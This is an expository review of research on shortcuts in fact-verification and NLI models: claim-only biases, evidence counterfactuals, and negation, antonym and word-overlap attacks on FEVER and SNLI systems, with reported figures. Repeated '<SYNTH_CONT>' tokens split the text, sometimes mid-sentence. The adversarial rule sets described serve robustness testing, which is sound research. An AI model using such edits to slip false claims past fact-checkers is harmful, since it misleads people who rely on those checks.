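The precision and recall figures for ClimateFEVER, a dataset of claims about climate change, imply that about 72% of its claims have the same label, so the weakest model did no better than always giving that label. The FEVEROUS results are more informative because the researchers drew a sample with equal numbers of each label. The models scored 11 to 14 points above chance, although the dataset's creators had found almost no claim-only bias.

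Knowledge explains this more easily than cues do. BERT learned the habits of FEVER's annotators from thousands of labelled claims, but these models received no labelled claims from FEVEROUS. They may instead have memorized the facts from their training text, or even the dataset itself, a possibility Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. A model could also have a general tendency to reject claims with certain wording, which the experiment does not test.

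*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine datasets. It measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, where 50% is chance. Three small models averaged 72.0% when judging the claims alone and 77.5% with web search results added. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, averaged 84.0% without search.

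Some of the nine datasets offer few cues because their claims are built from templates, as in "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". A false claim can differ only in the place name, so a model needs geographical knowledge to judge it. Scores on these datasets were so high that Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect some models or methods had already been exposed to them. Judging a claim by the probability the model assigns to the sentence worked better for popular subjects, as one would expect if the model has memorized facts about them. But asking the model for a verdict had its greatest advantage on the rarest subjects, which does not fit a simple explanation based on memorization.

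### Whether full models ignore the evidence

Even when the claim is enough to predict the verdict, a full model may still use the evidence. Gururangan and colleagues split NLI test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. On SNLI, the full model ESIM got 92.6% of easy examples right and 71.3% of hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched test set, the figures were 86.2% and 59.3%. The researchers inferred that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, which is close to concluding that the models ignore the premise.

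But a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard example wrong. ESIM got most of them right, so it must often have used the premise. Its lower score on hard examples could come from reliance on cues, but examples without a helpful cue may also be harder for other reasons.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) raises the more general objection that a successful partial-input baseline proves that a cue exists, not that models use it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the partial-input classifier and the full model are different models. A classifier that never receives evidence can learn only from the claim, while a full model may learn to compare the claim with the evidence. Deleting the evidence from a full model's input at test time would not show whether the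 model normally relies on the cue, because it might behave oddly on input unlike its training data.

A better test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited 300 SNLI premises by hand to change the correct label. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, so the examples were likely to contain cues to the original label. In one, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise places her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the edited premise places her in the Sahara. A RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) given both the premise and the hypothesis would have kept its original answer if it ignored the premise.

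RoBERTa usually changed its answer correctly. It got 90% right when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, the NLI counterpart of a change from REFUTES to SUPPORTS. Accuracy was between 76% and 78% for four of the other five types of change, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. The average was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. On another 300 edits, to a related dataset called δ-SNLI, accuracy was about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring context, not proof that it is. Their results support this, although cues may still override the premise in some cases, given the 42% accuracy on changes from neutral to entailment.

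In a larger test, Elazar and colleagues replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which should make the correct label neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its original prediction of entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a dataset with weak hypothesis cues, twelve models did so 97% to 100% of the time, excluding two that had failed to learn the task. On MultiNLI, the range was 47% to 82%, so models often kept their original prediction even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis.

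The strength of the cues did not reliably predict how often models responded to a changed premise. On three reading-comprehension datasets, a model given only part of the input beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models given the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Ordinary accuracy did not predict the response rate either. Adding mismatched pairs to T5-large's training data raised its response rate on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% but left its accuracy at 89.3%. When GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it responded less often to a changed premise.

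These two sets of results are compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger used SNLI, which Elazar and colleagues excluded because its premises are so similar that a random swap often leaves the two sentences related. A random premise is also an easy test for a model that relies on shared words, because unrelated sentences share few words.

*Get Your Vitamin C!* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) paired FEVER claims with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict between them in only 56% of cases, and a larger version did so in 65%. Adding similar pairs to the training data raised these figures to 86% and 91%. So FEVER-trained verifiers do use evidence, but often not closely enough. An unchanged verdict is not always evidence of claim-only bias, since a verifier that relies on word overlap would also treat two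 nearly identical sentences alike.

### When prior knowledge overrides the evidence

If a large language model's verdict does not change with the evidence, the cause may be the model's prior belief about the claim. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to judge real fact-checked claims several times without evidence. They counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then gave a model accurate evidence if its verdict was wrong, and evidence altered to contradict the truth if its verdict was right.

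When given accurate evidence, the models corrected only 25% to 44% of their confident errors. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly without evidence, but it corrected just 30% of its confident errors when given evidence. A model can therefore score well on claims alone and still often fail to correct its errors when given evidence, even when no cue in the wording is responsible.

When the models were confidently right and the evidence was false, they kept their original verdict 30% to 72% of the time. Sun and colleagues count this as a success because the verdict remains true. Under FEVER's definition it would be an error, since the correct label depends on the evidence given. A fact-checker that may retrieve unreliable pages needs some resistance to false evidence, but that resistance must count as a failure in a test of whether a verifier uses its evidence.

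### What a low claim-only score can miss

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a claim-only classifier performs at chance on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis in SNLI, chosen so that only the pair revealed the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, while A with F meant contradiction. The code words don't help a classifier that receives only one of the sentences, but a model that receives both can reach 100% accuracy by memorising nine pairs.

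They then looked for a natural equivalent in the original SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise to the input of their hypothesis-only BERT raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model now solved 15% of the examples it had gotten wrong with the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". A camera doesn't rule out crying, but the most similar training examples describe children smiling at cameras and are labeled contradiction.

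In fact verification, word overlap between claim and evidence is a more obvious shortcut of this kind, and a claim-only classifier cannot detect it either. The low scores on FEVEROUS and MEVER are good evidence that the wording of their claims reveals little about the verdict, but a verifier could still do well on either dataset by matching words.

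## Experiments that negate the claim and reverse its correct verdict

If a claim is negated and its evidence stays the same, a verifier that compares the two should change its verdict. Thorne and Vlachos tested this on FEVER by automatically negating claims and giving them to six systems, including the four best from the first FEVER competition. All six lost accuracy, and five were right less than half the time on the harder negations.

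### How the rules work

Thorne and Vlachos first counted the bigrams in FEVER's training claims. The annotators had relied on a few constructions, such as "is a", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in", so a small set of rules could cover many claims. Each rule has a pattern, which is a regular expression describing a sentence with gaps, and a template, which copies the text that filled the gaps into a new sentence. The evidence stays the same and the rule determines the new label, so nobody has to annotate the new claims.

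There were 65 rules in three groups:

| Group | Rules | Pattern | New claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 23 | X is a Y | There exists a Y called X | Unchanged |
| Simple negation | 19 | X was an Y | X was not an Y | Reversed |
| Complex negation | 23 | X was directed by Y | There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y | Reversed |

The simple negations mostly negate the verb, sometimes with "certainly" or "definitely" for emphasis. The complex ones both negate and reword the claim, and some contain no "not". For example, one rule changes a claim that somebody is American to say that they "originated from outside the United States", which reverses the meaning without any common negation cues.

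In the development set, 2,708 claims matched a pattern, and the rules turned them into 29,495 new claims, about eleven for each original. The new claims are therefore far from independent, and a verifier's failure on one template may be counted hundreds of times.

Of the four competition systems, NSMN, HexaF and Athene use variants of ESIM, and Papelo uses a transformer. The other two were baselines that found evidence with TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with the claim, and then applied either decomposable attention or ESIM. HexaF had an advantage because its released version was trained on the development claims that the rules edited.

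### Accuracy with oracle evidence

Thorne and Vlachos tested the two baseline inference models with oracle evidence and compared their accuracy on the new and original claims.

| Inference model | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Rewording | 88.7% | 76.8% |
| Decomposable attention | Simple negation | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| Decomposable attention | Complex negation | 88.5% | 48.9% |
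| ESIM | Rewording | 88.3% | 72.1% |
| ESIM | Simple negation | 88.7% | 57.9% |
| ESIM | Complex negation | 86.5% | 53.9% |

The rewordings serve as a control. The models lost 12 and 16 points on them, so unfamiliar phrasing hurts performance somewhat even when the correct label stays the same. The models lost more than 30 points on simple negations, although these change less of the sentence. ESIM lost 31 points on simple negations and 33 on complex ones, which also reword the claim. This suggests that the negation itself was the main difficulty for ESIM. Decomposable attention lost 8 points more on complex negations than on simple ones.

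The comparison with rewordings is not exact. The rules reworded claims with all three labels but negated only SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims, so NOT ENOUGH INFO is always the wrong answer for a negated claim.

### Accuracy of the full systems

The next table gives label accuracy when each system had to find its own evidence.

| System | Simple negation, before | After | Complex negation, before | After |
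|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF and decomposable attention | 68.2% | 53.6% | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| TF-IDF and ESIM | 61.3% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 47.8% |
| NSMN | 75.5% | 53.7% | 75.2% | 44.5% |
| HexaF | 82.2% | 56.6% | 82.4% | 50.0% |
| Athene | 71.5% | 57.0% | 71.2% | 53.0% |
| Papelo | 68.5% | 42.9% | 69.3% | 30.0% |

The baselines lost less than they had with oracle evidence, but only because poor retrieval had already lowered their scores on the original claims.

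Athene had the highest accuracy on both kinds of negation, but when Thorne and Vlachos inspected its output, they found that it labelled most of the edited claims SUPPORTS. That label is correct for every negated REFUTES claim, whatever the evidence contains. On the rewordings, which include all three labels, Athene's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 40.3%, the lowest of the six systems.

Papelo mostly predicted NOT ENOUGH INFO, seemingly because of its retrieval step, which selects evidence sentences with an entailment classifier and discards those classified as insufficient to decide the claim. Across all the edited claims, the share of the annotated evidence that Papelo retrieved dropped from 68.7% to 48.5%, while the other retrieval methods lost only 2 to 6 points. With much of the evidence missing, NOT ENOUGH INFO was the likely verdict. Papelo could still score well on rewordings this way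 because some of those claims really are NOT ENOUGH INFO and the FEVER score requires no evidence for that label.

### Why an average near 50% is ambiguous

Either of two opposite shortcuts could produce these results: treating "not" as a sign of REFUTES, or overlooking it and answering SUPPORTS because of shared words. The Bullitt example gives four cases:

| Claim before negation | Correct label after negation | Verifier that relies on "not" | Verifier that relies on word overlap |
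|---|---|---|---|
| Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates (SUPPORTS) | REFUTES | REFUTES, right | SUPPORTS, wrong |
| Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni (REFUTES) | SUPPORTS | REFUTES, wrong | SUPPORTS, right |

Let s be the share of negated claims that were SUPPORTS before the edit. Let a₁ be the verifier's accuracy on those claims after negation and a₂ its accuracy on the claims that were REFUTES. Then

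overall accuracy = s · a₁ + (1 − s) · a₂

A verifier that relies entirely on "not" gets every negated claim right if the original was SUPPORTS and wrong if it was REFUTES, so its overall accuracy equals the share of claims that were originally SUPPORTS. Relying entirely on word overlap gives the opposite results, and accuracy equals the share that were originally REFUTES. If the claims were originally split evenly between the two labels, both verifiers score 50%, the same as guessing at random. With that split, the 57% that decomposable attention scored on simple negations could come from 100% on one group and 14% on the other, in either order, or from 57% on both.

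Separate results for the two groups would show which shortcut the models used, but Thorne and Vlachos published neither these results nor s. They suspected word overlap, because NLI models had shown a similar weakness with antonyms. Their observation about Athene fits this explanation, since a verifier that relied on "not" would have answered REFUTES. Papelo's NOT ENOUGH INFO answers fit neither shortcut. For the two models with oracle evidence, the published figures do not favour either explanation. A model could also rely on the cue for some claims and on overlap for others.

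Some evidence that models use negation as a cue comes from NLI. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) reports that models predicted entailment more often when the hypothesis contained no negation. A model that linked negation with contradiction would behave this way, but so would an accurate model if the entailed hypotheses in the test happened to contain fewer negations.

### Negated claims with the wrong label

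One of the printed rules appears to give some claims the wrong label. It turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". If the original claim is supported, the new one is false, as intended. But if the original is refuted because it names the wrong birthplace, the new claim is also false, since the person was still born somewhere. Reversing the label to SUPPORTS would then be a mistake.

A later version of the rules deals with this problem. *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022) lists an expanded set of 103 rules, and applies "was never born", "never died" and "has not died" only to claims labelled SUPPORTS. The two papers from 2019 print the "never born" template without any condition, so it is unclear from them whether the first experiments had the same restriction.

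Other rules in the thesis still look unsafe:

- A supported claim that somebody is an American actor becomes the claim that the person is a Canadian actor, with the label REFUTES. Under FEVER's guidelines the label should be NOT ENOUGH INFO, because people can hold two citizenships.
- A claim about an American can be false for a reason other than nationality. "Bullitt is an American cartoon" is false because Bullitt is not a cartoon, and it remains false if the rule moves the film's origin outside the United States. The rule would nevertheless change the label to SUPPORTS.
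- One template turns "directed by" into "not involved in the production of". (The thesis prints the film and the director in each other's places, presumably by mistake.) Applied to the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt, it would produce the claim that D'Antoni had no part in producing the film, labelled SUPPORTS. D'Antoni was the producer, so the correct label is REFUTES.

In each case, the rule negates only part of the original claim or something the claim did not assert. Placing "not" before the main verb is less likely to cause this error.

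Inspections suggest that such errors are too rare to explain the results. Thorne and Vlachos read 300 edited claims and accepted 270. Of the 30 they rejected, 21 used "it" for a person, and most of the others came from sentences too complicated for the rules. That inspection mainly covered grammar, but the later ones also covered whether the evidence justified the label. In samples of roughly 100 claims of each kind, Thorne accepted 95.7% of simple negations and 88.5% of complex ones. Thorne accepted 91.2% of unedited FEVER claims in the same inspection, so the simple negations were about as clean as the original data.

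These rates are for the larger set of rules, but they allow a rough estimate. If 11.5% of the complex negations were faulty and every faulty one counted against the verifier, they would account for about 12 of the 40 points that decomposable attention lost.

### Potency, a score that allows for faulty claims

In a follow-up the same year, Thorne and colleagues built the correctness rate into the score for an attack. They define the potency of an attack a as

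Potency(a) = cₐ · (1/|S|) · Σ (1 − f(s, a))

Here cₐ is the correctness rate, the share of the attack's claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled, S is the set of systems under attack, and f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on the edited claims. Potency is the average error rate across all the systems, multiplied by the correctness rate.

For the handwritten rules, the six systems had FEVER scores of 56.36%, 48.85%, 45.25%, 31.53%, 20.72% and 18.32%. Their average is 36.84%, so the error rate, or raw potency, is 63.16%. Because 89.5% of the claims were correct, the potency is 63.16% × 0.895 = 56.53%.

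| Source of claims | Raw potency | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unedited FEVER claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, best version | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Word substitution and paraphrase | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

SEARs (Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules) automatically searches for rewordings that change a particular model's prediction. It often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", which can change what a claim means. The substitution method caused the most errors, but two thirds of its claims were faulty, so its potency is about half that of leaving the claims unchanged.

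Multiplying the two rates assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and faulty claims. Errors on correct claims would make up 52.7% of all results if systems failed on every faulty claim produced by the rules, and 63.2% if they failed on none. The rules have the highest potency in both cases.

The 56.53% reflects not only negation but also rewordings, which change no labels, and failures to retrieve the evidence. Unedited claims already produce a raw potency of 44.79%, so the edits add 18 points.

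Thorne's thesis measures the groups separately on five systems, one of them a newer pipeline built on RoBERTa. The potency was 40.33% for simple negations, 39.47% for complex negations and 39.61% for rewordings, against 33.78% for unedited claims. This small gap does not show that negation is almost harmless, because the comparison is uneven. The negated claims have only two possible labels, but the raw figure for unedited claims, 37.04%, is exactly what the systems' scores in the original competition imply, and those scores cover all three labels.

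Scores fell less for newer inference models. In the thesis, with oracle evidence and all the rules combined, ESIM fell from 76.8% to 49.2%, BERT from 85.4% to 62.0% and RoBERTa from 86.9% to 67.4%.

Thorne and colleagues also ranked the systems by resilience, their average FEVER score across the attacks, giving more weight to attacks that produced more correct claims. Papelo came first with 58.66%, ahead of the competition's winner, NSMN, with 51.09%, even though Papelo had been the least accurate system on negated claims. Only one of the attacks in the ranking involved negation, and Papelo's frequent NOT ENOUGH INFO answers lowered its score less on the others.

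### Negated pairs in natural language inference

NLI researchers have tested negation with labels assigned by hand. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MultiNLI and the older RTE, whose only labels are entailment and no entailment. They added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which produced 4,500 new pairs. Two annotators labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements.

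Simply reversing the original labels would not have produced the correct ones. Reversal works for the premise "Young man walking dog", which contradicts the hypothesis that the man is walking his cat and entails the negated hypothesis. But it fails for the premise that Dr. Pridi was forced into exile and Field Marshal Pibul took power, which entails that Pibul was a field marshal and still does when "not" is added before "forced into exile". After the annotators negated only the hypothesis, 41.0% of the SNLI pairs and 47.6% of the MultiNLI pairs were contradictions, so a model that treated every negated hypothesis as a contradiction would be wrong more than half of the time.

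Negating the hypothesis corresponds to negating a claim. These are RoBERTa's results on such pairs, after training on each dataset's original examples:

| Dataset | Original pairs | Hypothesis negated | Most common label after negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8% | 51.4% | No entailment, 91.0% |
| SNLI | 91.6% | 63.6% | Contradiction, 41.0% |
| MultiNLI | 87.9% | 70.4% | Contradiction, 47.6% |

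Unlike the FEVER averages, the RTE figures show the direction of the errors. RoBERTa was wrong on 48.6% of the pairs. Only 9.0% of the pairs were entailments, so even if RoBERTa got all of those wrong, it also predicted entailment in another 39.6% of pairs, where the negated hypothesis did not follow from the premise. BERT, with 39.2% accuracy, made this second error in at least 51.8% of pairs. A model that took "not" as a sign of no entailment would have scored 91%. These models were overlooking the negation, as a model relying on word overlap would.

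That result may not carry over to FEVER. RTE has fewer than 6,000 pairs and only 7% of its sentences contain a negation, so a model has little opportunity to learn a negation cue from it. FEVER's training claims contain a much stronger negation cue.

Negating the premise was harder on SNLI, where RoBERTa scored 46.4%, less than the 62.0% that always answering neutral would score. In fact verification, this would correspond to evidence that contains a negation. Negation is fairly uncommon in Wikipedia, where Hossain and colleagues found it in 8.7% of sentences, compared with 17% to 30% in reviews, conversations, books and other general English.

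Training on negated examples helped more on some datasets than on others. Hossain and colleagues added 70% of the new negated pairs to the training data and tested three models on the rest. Accuracy rose from 43–53% to 69–75% on SNLI, but only from about 64% to 66–70% on MultiNLI. On RTE it rose to 84–88%. Some of the RTE gain may come only from the new label balance, because 79% of the negated RTE pairs are not entailments.

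### Removing a negation

Deleting "not" can also reverse the correct label. The label for "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Peter Yates" changes from REFUTES to SUPPORTS, and the label for "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" changes from SUPPORTS to REFUTES.

Accuracy after the deletion does not show which of the two shortcuts a verifier uses. A verifier that relies on word overlap answers SUPPORTS to both new claims, and so does one that relies on "not", provided that it answers SUPPORTS when the word is missing. Both are right about Yates and wrong about D'Antoni. Only a comparison with their earlier predictions distinguishes them. The verifier that relies on "not" changes from REFUTES to SUPPORTS in both cases, while the other answers SUPPORTS throughout.

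A deletion test that used FEVER's own negated claims would also be too easy. Claims containing "did not" are mostly REFUTES, so most deletions that reverse the label would produce SUPPORTS claims, which a model using either shortcut would label correctly.

Deleting a negation doesn't always change the label, either. Hossain and colleagues read 100 pairs with negations from each NLI dataset and judged whether the label would stay the same without the negation. It would stay the same in 48% of the SNLI pairs, 52% of the MultiNLI pairs and 76% of the RTE pairs. In one SNLI example, a man with no shirt on performs with a baton, and the hypothesis is that a man is doing things with a baton, so whether he wears a shirt doesn't affect the label. Among contradictions, however, the negation was irrelevant in only 24% of the pairs from both SNLI and MultiNLI, so deleting it from a contradiction usually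 changes the label.

### Fake-news detectors that receive no evidence

*An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (Flores and Hao, 2022) tested two BERT classifiers that judge a text without comparing it with evidence. One was trained on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements with truth ratings, and the other on a Kaggle dataset of news articles from the 2016 US election. A script searched each text for verbs such as "is", "was" and "should", then added "not" if it was missing or removed it if it was present. For example, "the source of hacked emails is not Russia" became "the source of hacked emails is Russia".

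Flores and Hao assumed that an ideal detector would give a text and its negation opposite labels. The LIAR model changed its label for 15.5% of the texts and the Kaggle model for 0.3%. The script does not always negate a whole sentence, so some texts may not have needed the opposite label, but that hardly matters for a result as low as 0.3%.

The Kaggle model had 98.8% accuracy on unedited articles. Since its labels almost never changed when an article's assertions were reversed, it must have been relying on something else, perhaps style, topic or the names in the text. The LIAR model's higher rate of label changes is not good evidence of understanding either. Its accuracy was only 57.5% on two labels, and a classifier that uncertain may change its answer after almost any edit. Flores and Hao found that replacing politicians' names with names from the opposing party changed more of its labels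 (20.0%) than negation did.

The average probability of "fake" rose by 0.021 for the LIAR model and barely moved for the Kaggle model. A small average alone does not rule out a negation cue, because the script both adds and removes "not" and the two effects could cancel. But a strong cue would have changed many labels in both directions, and the Kaggle model's labels hardly changed, so its problem was too little sensitivity to negation rather than too much.

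### Evidence from systems in use

Thorne and Vlachos attacked research systems from a competition, and the other researchers trained their own models, so none of these experiments attacked a fact-checking service that the public or journalists were using. There seems to be no documented case of anyone using a negation to get a false claim past a deployed fact-checker. Most of the models are several years old, and large language models have their own difficulties with negation.

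The nearest evidence from commercial software comes from sentiment analysis rather than fact verification. Hossain and colleagues cite the CheckList tests, which found commercial systems unreliable when a sentence contained a negation.

*When Claims Evolve* (2025) reports that fact-checkers increasingly use claim-matching systems, which search for existing fact-checks of similar claims. It tested the underlying models, not a live service, and found that the kinds of edits people make when they repeat a claim online noticeably reduced standard models' ability to find the right fact-check. The overall drop is not specific to negation. Negation creates a further problem for claim matching because the fact-check of the original claim is still the right one to retrieve, but its verdict has to be reversed.

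## Experiments that replace a word with its opposite

If the evidence describes somebody as alive, the claim that the person is dead is as wrong as the claim that the person is not alive, but it contains no negation word. This makes failures easier to interpret than they are for negation. A verifier that predicts REFUTES when a claim contains "not" gets every negated SUPPORTS claim right, but that shortcut doesn't help it after an antonym swap. Relying on word overlap doesn't help either, because the rest of the claim still matches the evidence and the verifier still predicts SUPPORTS. An antonym can still act as a cue if it is associated with a verdict in the training data, as "lost" might be with REFUTES.

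### Which swaps change the correct label

The correct label after a swap depends on whether both words can be true of the same thing and whether both can be false of it. The table assumes that the rest of the claim is true.

| Words swapped | Both true? | Both false? | SUPPORTS claim becomes | REFUTES claim becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive, dead | No | No | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| hot, cold | No | Yes | REFUTES | Depends on the evidence |
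| born in France, born in Germany | No | Yes | REFUTES | Depends on the evidence |
| French, German (citizenship) | Yes | Yes | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Depends on the evidence |

Alive and dead are complementary opposites, which leave no third possibility. Hot and cold are gradable opposites, the two ends of a scale. Evidence that a drink is hot refutes the claim that it is cold, but evidence that it is not hot doesn't show that it is cold, because it could be lukewarm. French and German are not opposites, but they exclude each other when the claim is about a person's country of birth. They don't when it is about citizenship, because a person can have two.

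The FEVER guidelines assume that a person can have more than one occupation, just as they can have more than one citizenship. Thorne and colleagues report that the annotators, after conferring with the organisers, added a rule that an article calling somebody an actor does not refute the claim that the person was a lawyer. The guidelines also let annotators flag claims containing words such as "popular", "famous" or "rarely" as ambiguous, so gradable opposites are probably less common in FEVER than in ordinary writing.

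Swapping a word in a REFUTES claim rarely makes the claim true, because the new word has to be the correct one. If exactly one of k terms is correct and the claim uses a wrong one, a random replacement from the other k − 1 terms is correct with probability 1/(k − 1). The swap therefore always works for "alive" and "dead", where k is 2, but has only about a 2% chance of correcting a claim that names the wrong US state as somebody's birthplace, where k is 50. The swap also fails if it changes a word that did not make the claim false. For example, "Bullitt is an old movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is still false if "new" replaces "old". Negating the main verb avoids both problems because it denies the whole claim.

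Most tests of word swaps start from true sentences, so they contain mainly contradictions. A model that always predicted contradiction would do very well on them. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, which proves little unless the model also does well on a control, such as synonym swaps.

SNLI also defines contradiction more broadly than FEVER. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) explain that SNLI's crowd workers had to assume that both sentences describe the same event. On that assumption, a sentence about a president's visit to Alabama contradicts one about a visit to Mississippi. The pair would be neutral in older NLI datasets, and the claim would be labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO in FEVER.

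### The antonym stress test

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first read 100 errors that a leading model had made on MultiNLI. They attributed only 5% of these to antonyms. In one antonym error, Thorn says "Have her show it" in the premise, and the model did not recognize that telling her to hide it would contradict this.

To test antonyms on a larger scale, they took sentences from MultiNLI's development set and identified the sense of each noun and adjective. They then replaced the word with an antonym from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis, with contradiction as the label. This produced 1,561 pairs from genres that also occur in the training data and 1,734 from other genres.

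The six models Naik and colleagues tested scored between 63.5% and 74.8% on the ordinary development data. On the two sets of antonym pairs, the best scored 36.4% and 32.8%, and the worst scored 6.3% and 3.6%. On average, 86.4% and 87.6% of the errors were predictions of entailment, which Naik and colleagues attribute to the high word overlap between the sentences in each pair.

Faulty labels cannot explain scores this low. Three annotators checked 100 pairs, and at least two of them agreed that the sentences contradicted each other in 86 pairs. If the sample is representative, a perfect model would still have scored about 86%. However, all six models reduced each sentence to a single vector before comparing the two, which may have obscured one-word differences. The result may not apply to models that compare the sentences word by word.

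Models handled antonym pairs better when the pairs had appeared in contradictions in the training data. Naik and colleagues compared the best model on this test with one of the weaker ones. Of the antonym pairs in examples that both models got right, 89.8% had appeared in such contradictions, compared with 57.2% in examples that both got wrong. Having the pair in the training data was therefore often not enough for the models to answer correctly.

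They also sorted 100 shared successes and 100 shared failures by type of antonym. Complementary pairs accounted for 99 of the successes and 73 of the failures. Another 7 failures involved gradable pairs, and 20 involved relational pairs, which describe a relationship from its two sides, as "parent" and "child" do. Naik and colleagues conclude that relational and gradable antonyms are harder. But the two models shared 982 failures and only 171 successes. Scaling the samples up to these totals suggests that the models were right on only about 19% of the complementary pairs where both succeeded or both failed.

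The same test also suggests that accuracy on ordinary examples can overstate how well a model handles antonyms. On MultiNLI examples that annotators had marked as involving antonyms, the baseline models averaged 67%, whereas the two baselines scored between 3.6% and 13.2% on the stress test. In ordinary examples, the premise and hypothesis usually differ in more than one word, which gives a model other clues to the label.

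### Replacing single words in SNLI

Glockner and colleagues tested a wider range of replacements on models that compare sentences word by word. They took premises from SNLI's training set and created each hypothesis by replacing one word or short noun phrase, using only words found in the training set. Three crowd workers checked every pair. The resulting 8,193 pairs consist of 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% for SNLI's own test set.

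The table gives accuracy for three models trained on SNLI and for a rule that looks up the relation between the two words in WordNet. The residual encoder is a recurrent network that separately turns each sentence into a vector.

| Replacement | Pairs | Decomposable attention | ESIM | Residual encoder | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, such as "loves" and "dislikes" | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 95.5% |
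| Antonyms from WordNet, such as "sitting" and "standing" | 706 | 55.1% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 94.5% |
| Colours | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 98.7% |
| Countries | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th" | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 40.7% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 70.5% |
| All pairs, including other categories | 8,193 | 51.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 85.8% |

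On SNLI's own test set, the three models scored between 84.7% and 87.9%. Their high accuracy on synonyms may not reflect knowledge of word meanings, since a model that relied on word overlap would also predict entailment for these pairs. Glockner and colleagues favour the overlap explanation. Overlap cannot explain all the results, though, because a model that predicted entailment for every pair would have scored only 12% overall.

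The models' accuracy depended heavily on how often a pair of words had appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time for pairs with no such examples, 70.6% for pairs with one to four, and 98.5% for pairs with a hundred or more. Colours are common in SNLI's descriptions of photographs, which is consistent with the models' high scores on colour words.

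Word vectors probably add to the difficulty, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, and antonyms often occur in similar contexts. The accuracy of decomposable attention, which did not adjust its vectors during training, fell from 46.2% to 20.2% as the similarity between the contradictory words rose from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0. Giving ESIM the WordNet relations raised its accuracy to 83.5%, so a large part of what it lacked was knowledge about particular words.

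### Evidence for the word-overlap shortcut

A model can misjudge an antonym either because it has not learned the word's meaning or because it gives the word too little weight. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) rules out the first explanation by using the same words in the premise and the hypothesis and changing only their arrangement. For example, its test set, HANS, pairs the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", which the premise does not entail. The Bullitt claim poses almost the same problem.

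HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. A third of them test word overlap in general, and the rest test narrower forms of it, such as hypotheses that repeat an unbroken stretch of the premise. Half of the pairs in each group are entailments and half are not. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and obtained these results on the general group, where guessing would give 50%:

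| Model | MultiNLI test set | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses a parse of the sentence | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 16% |

BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, although other researchers had found that the same version of BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. Unlike BERT, crowd workers were almost as accurate on entailments (75%) as on the other pairs (77%), and averaged 76% overall. Three linguists averaged 97%.

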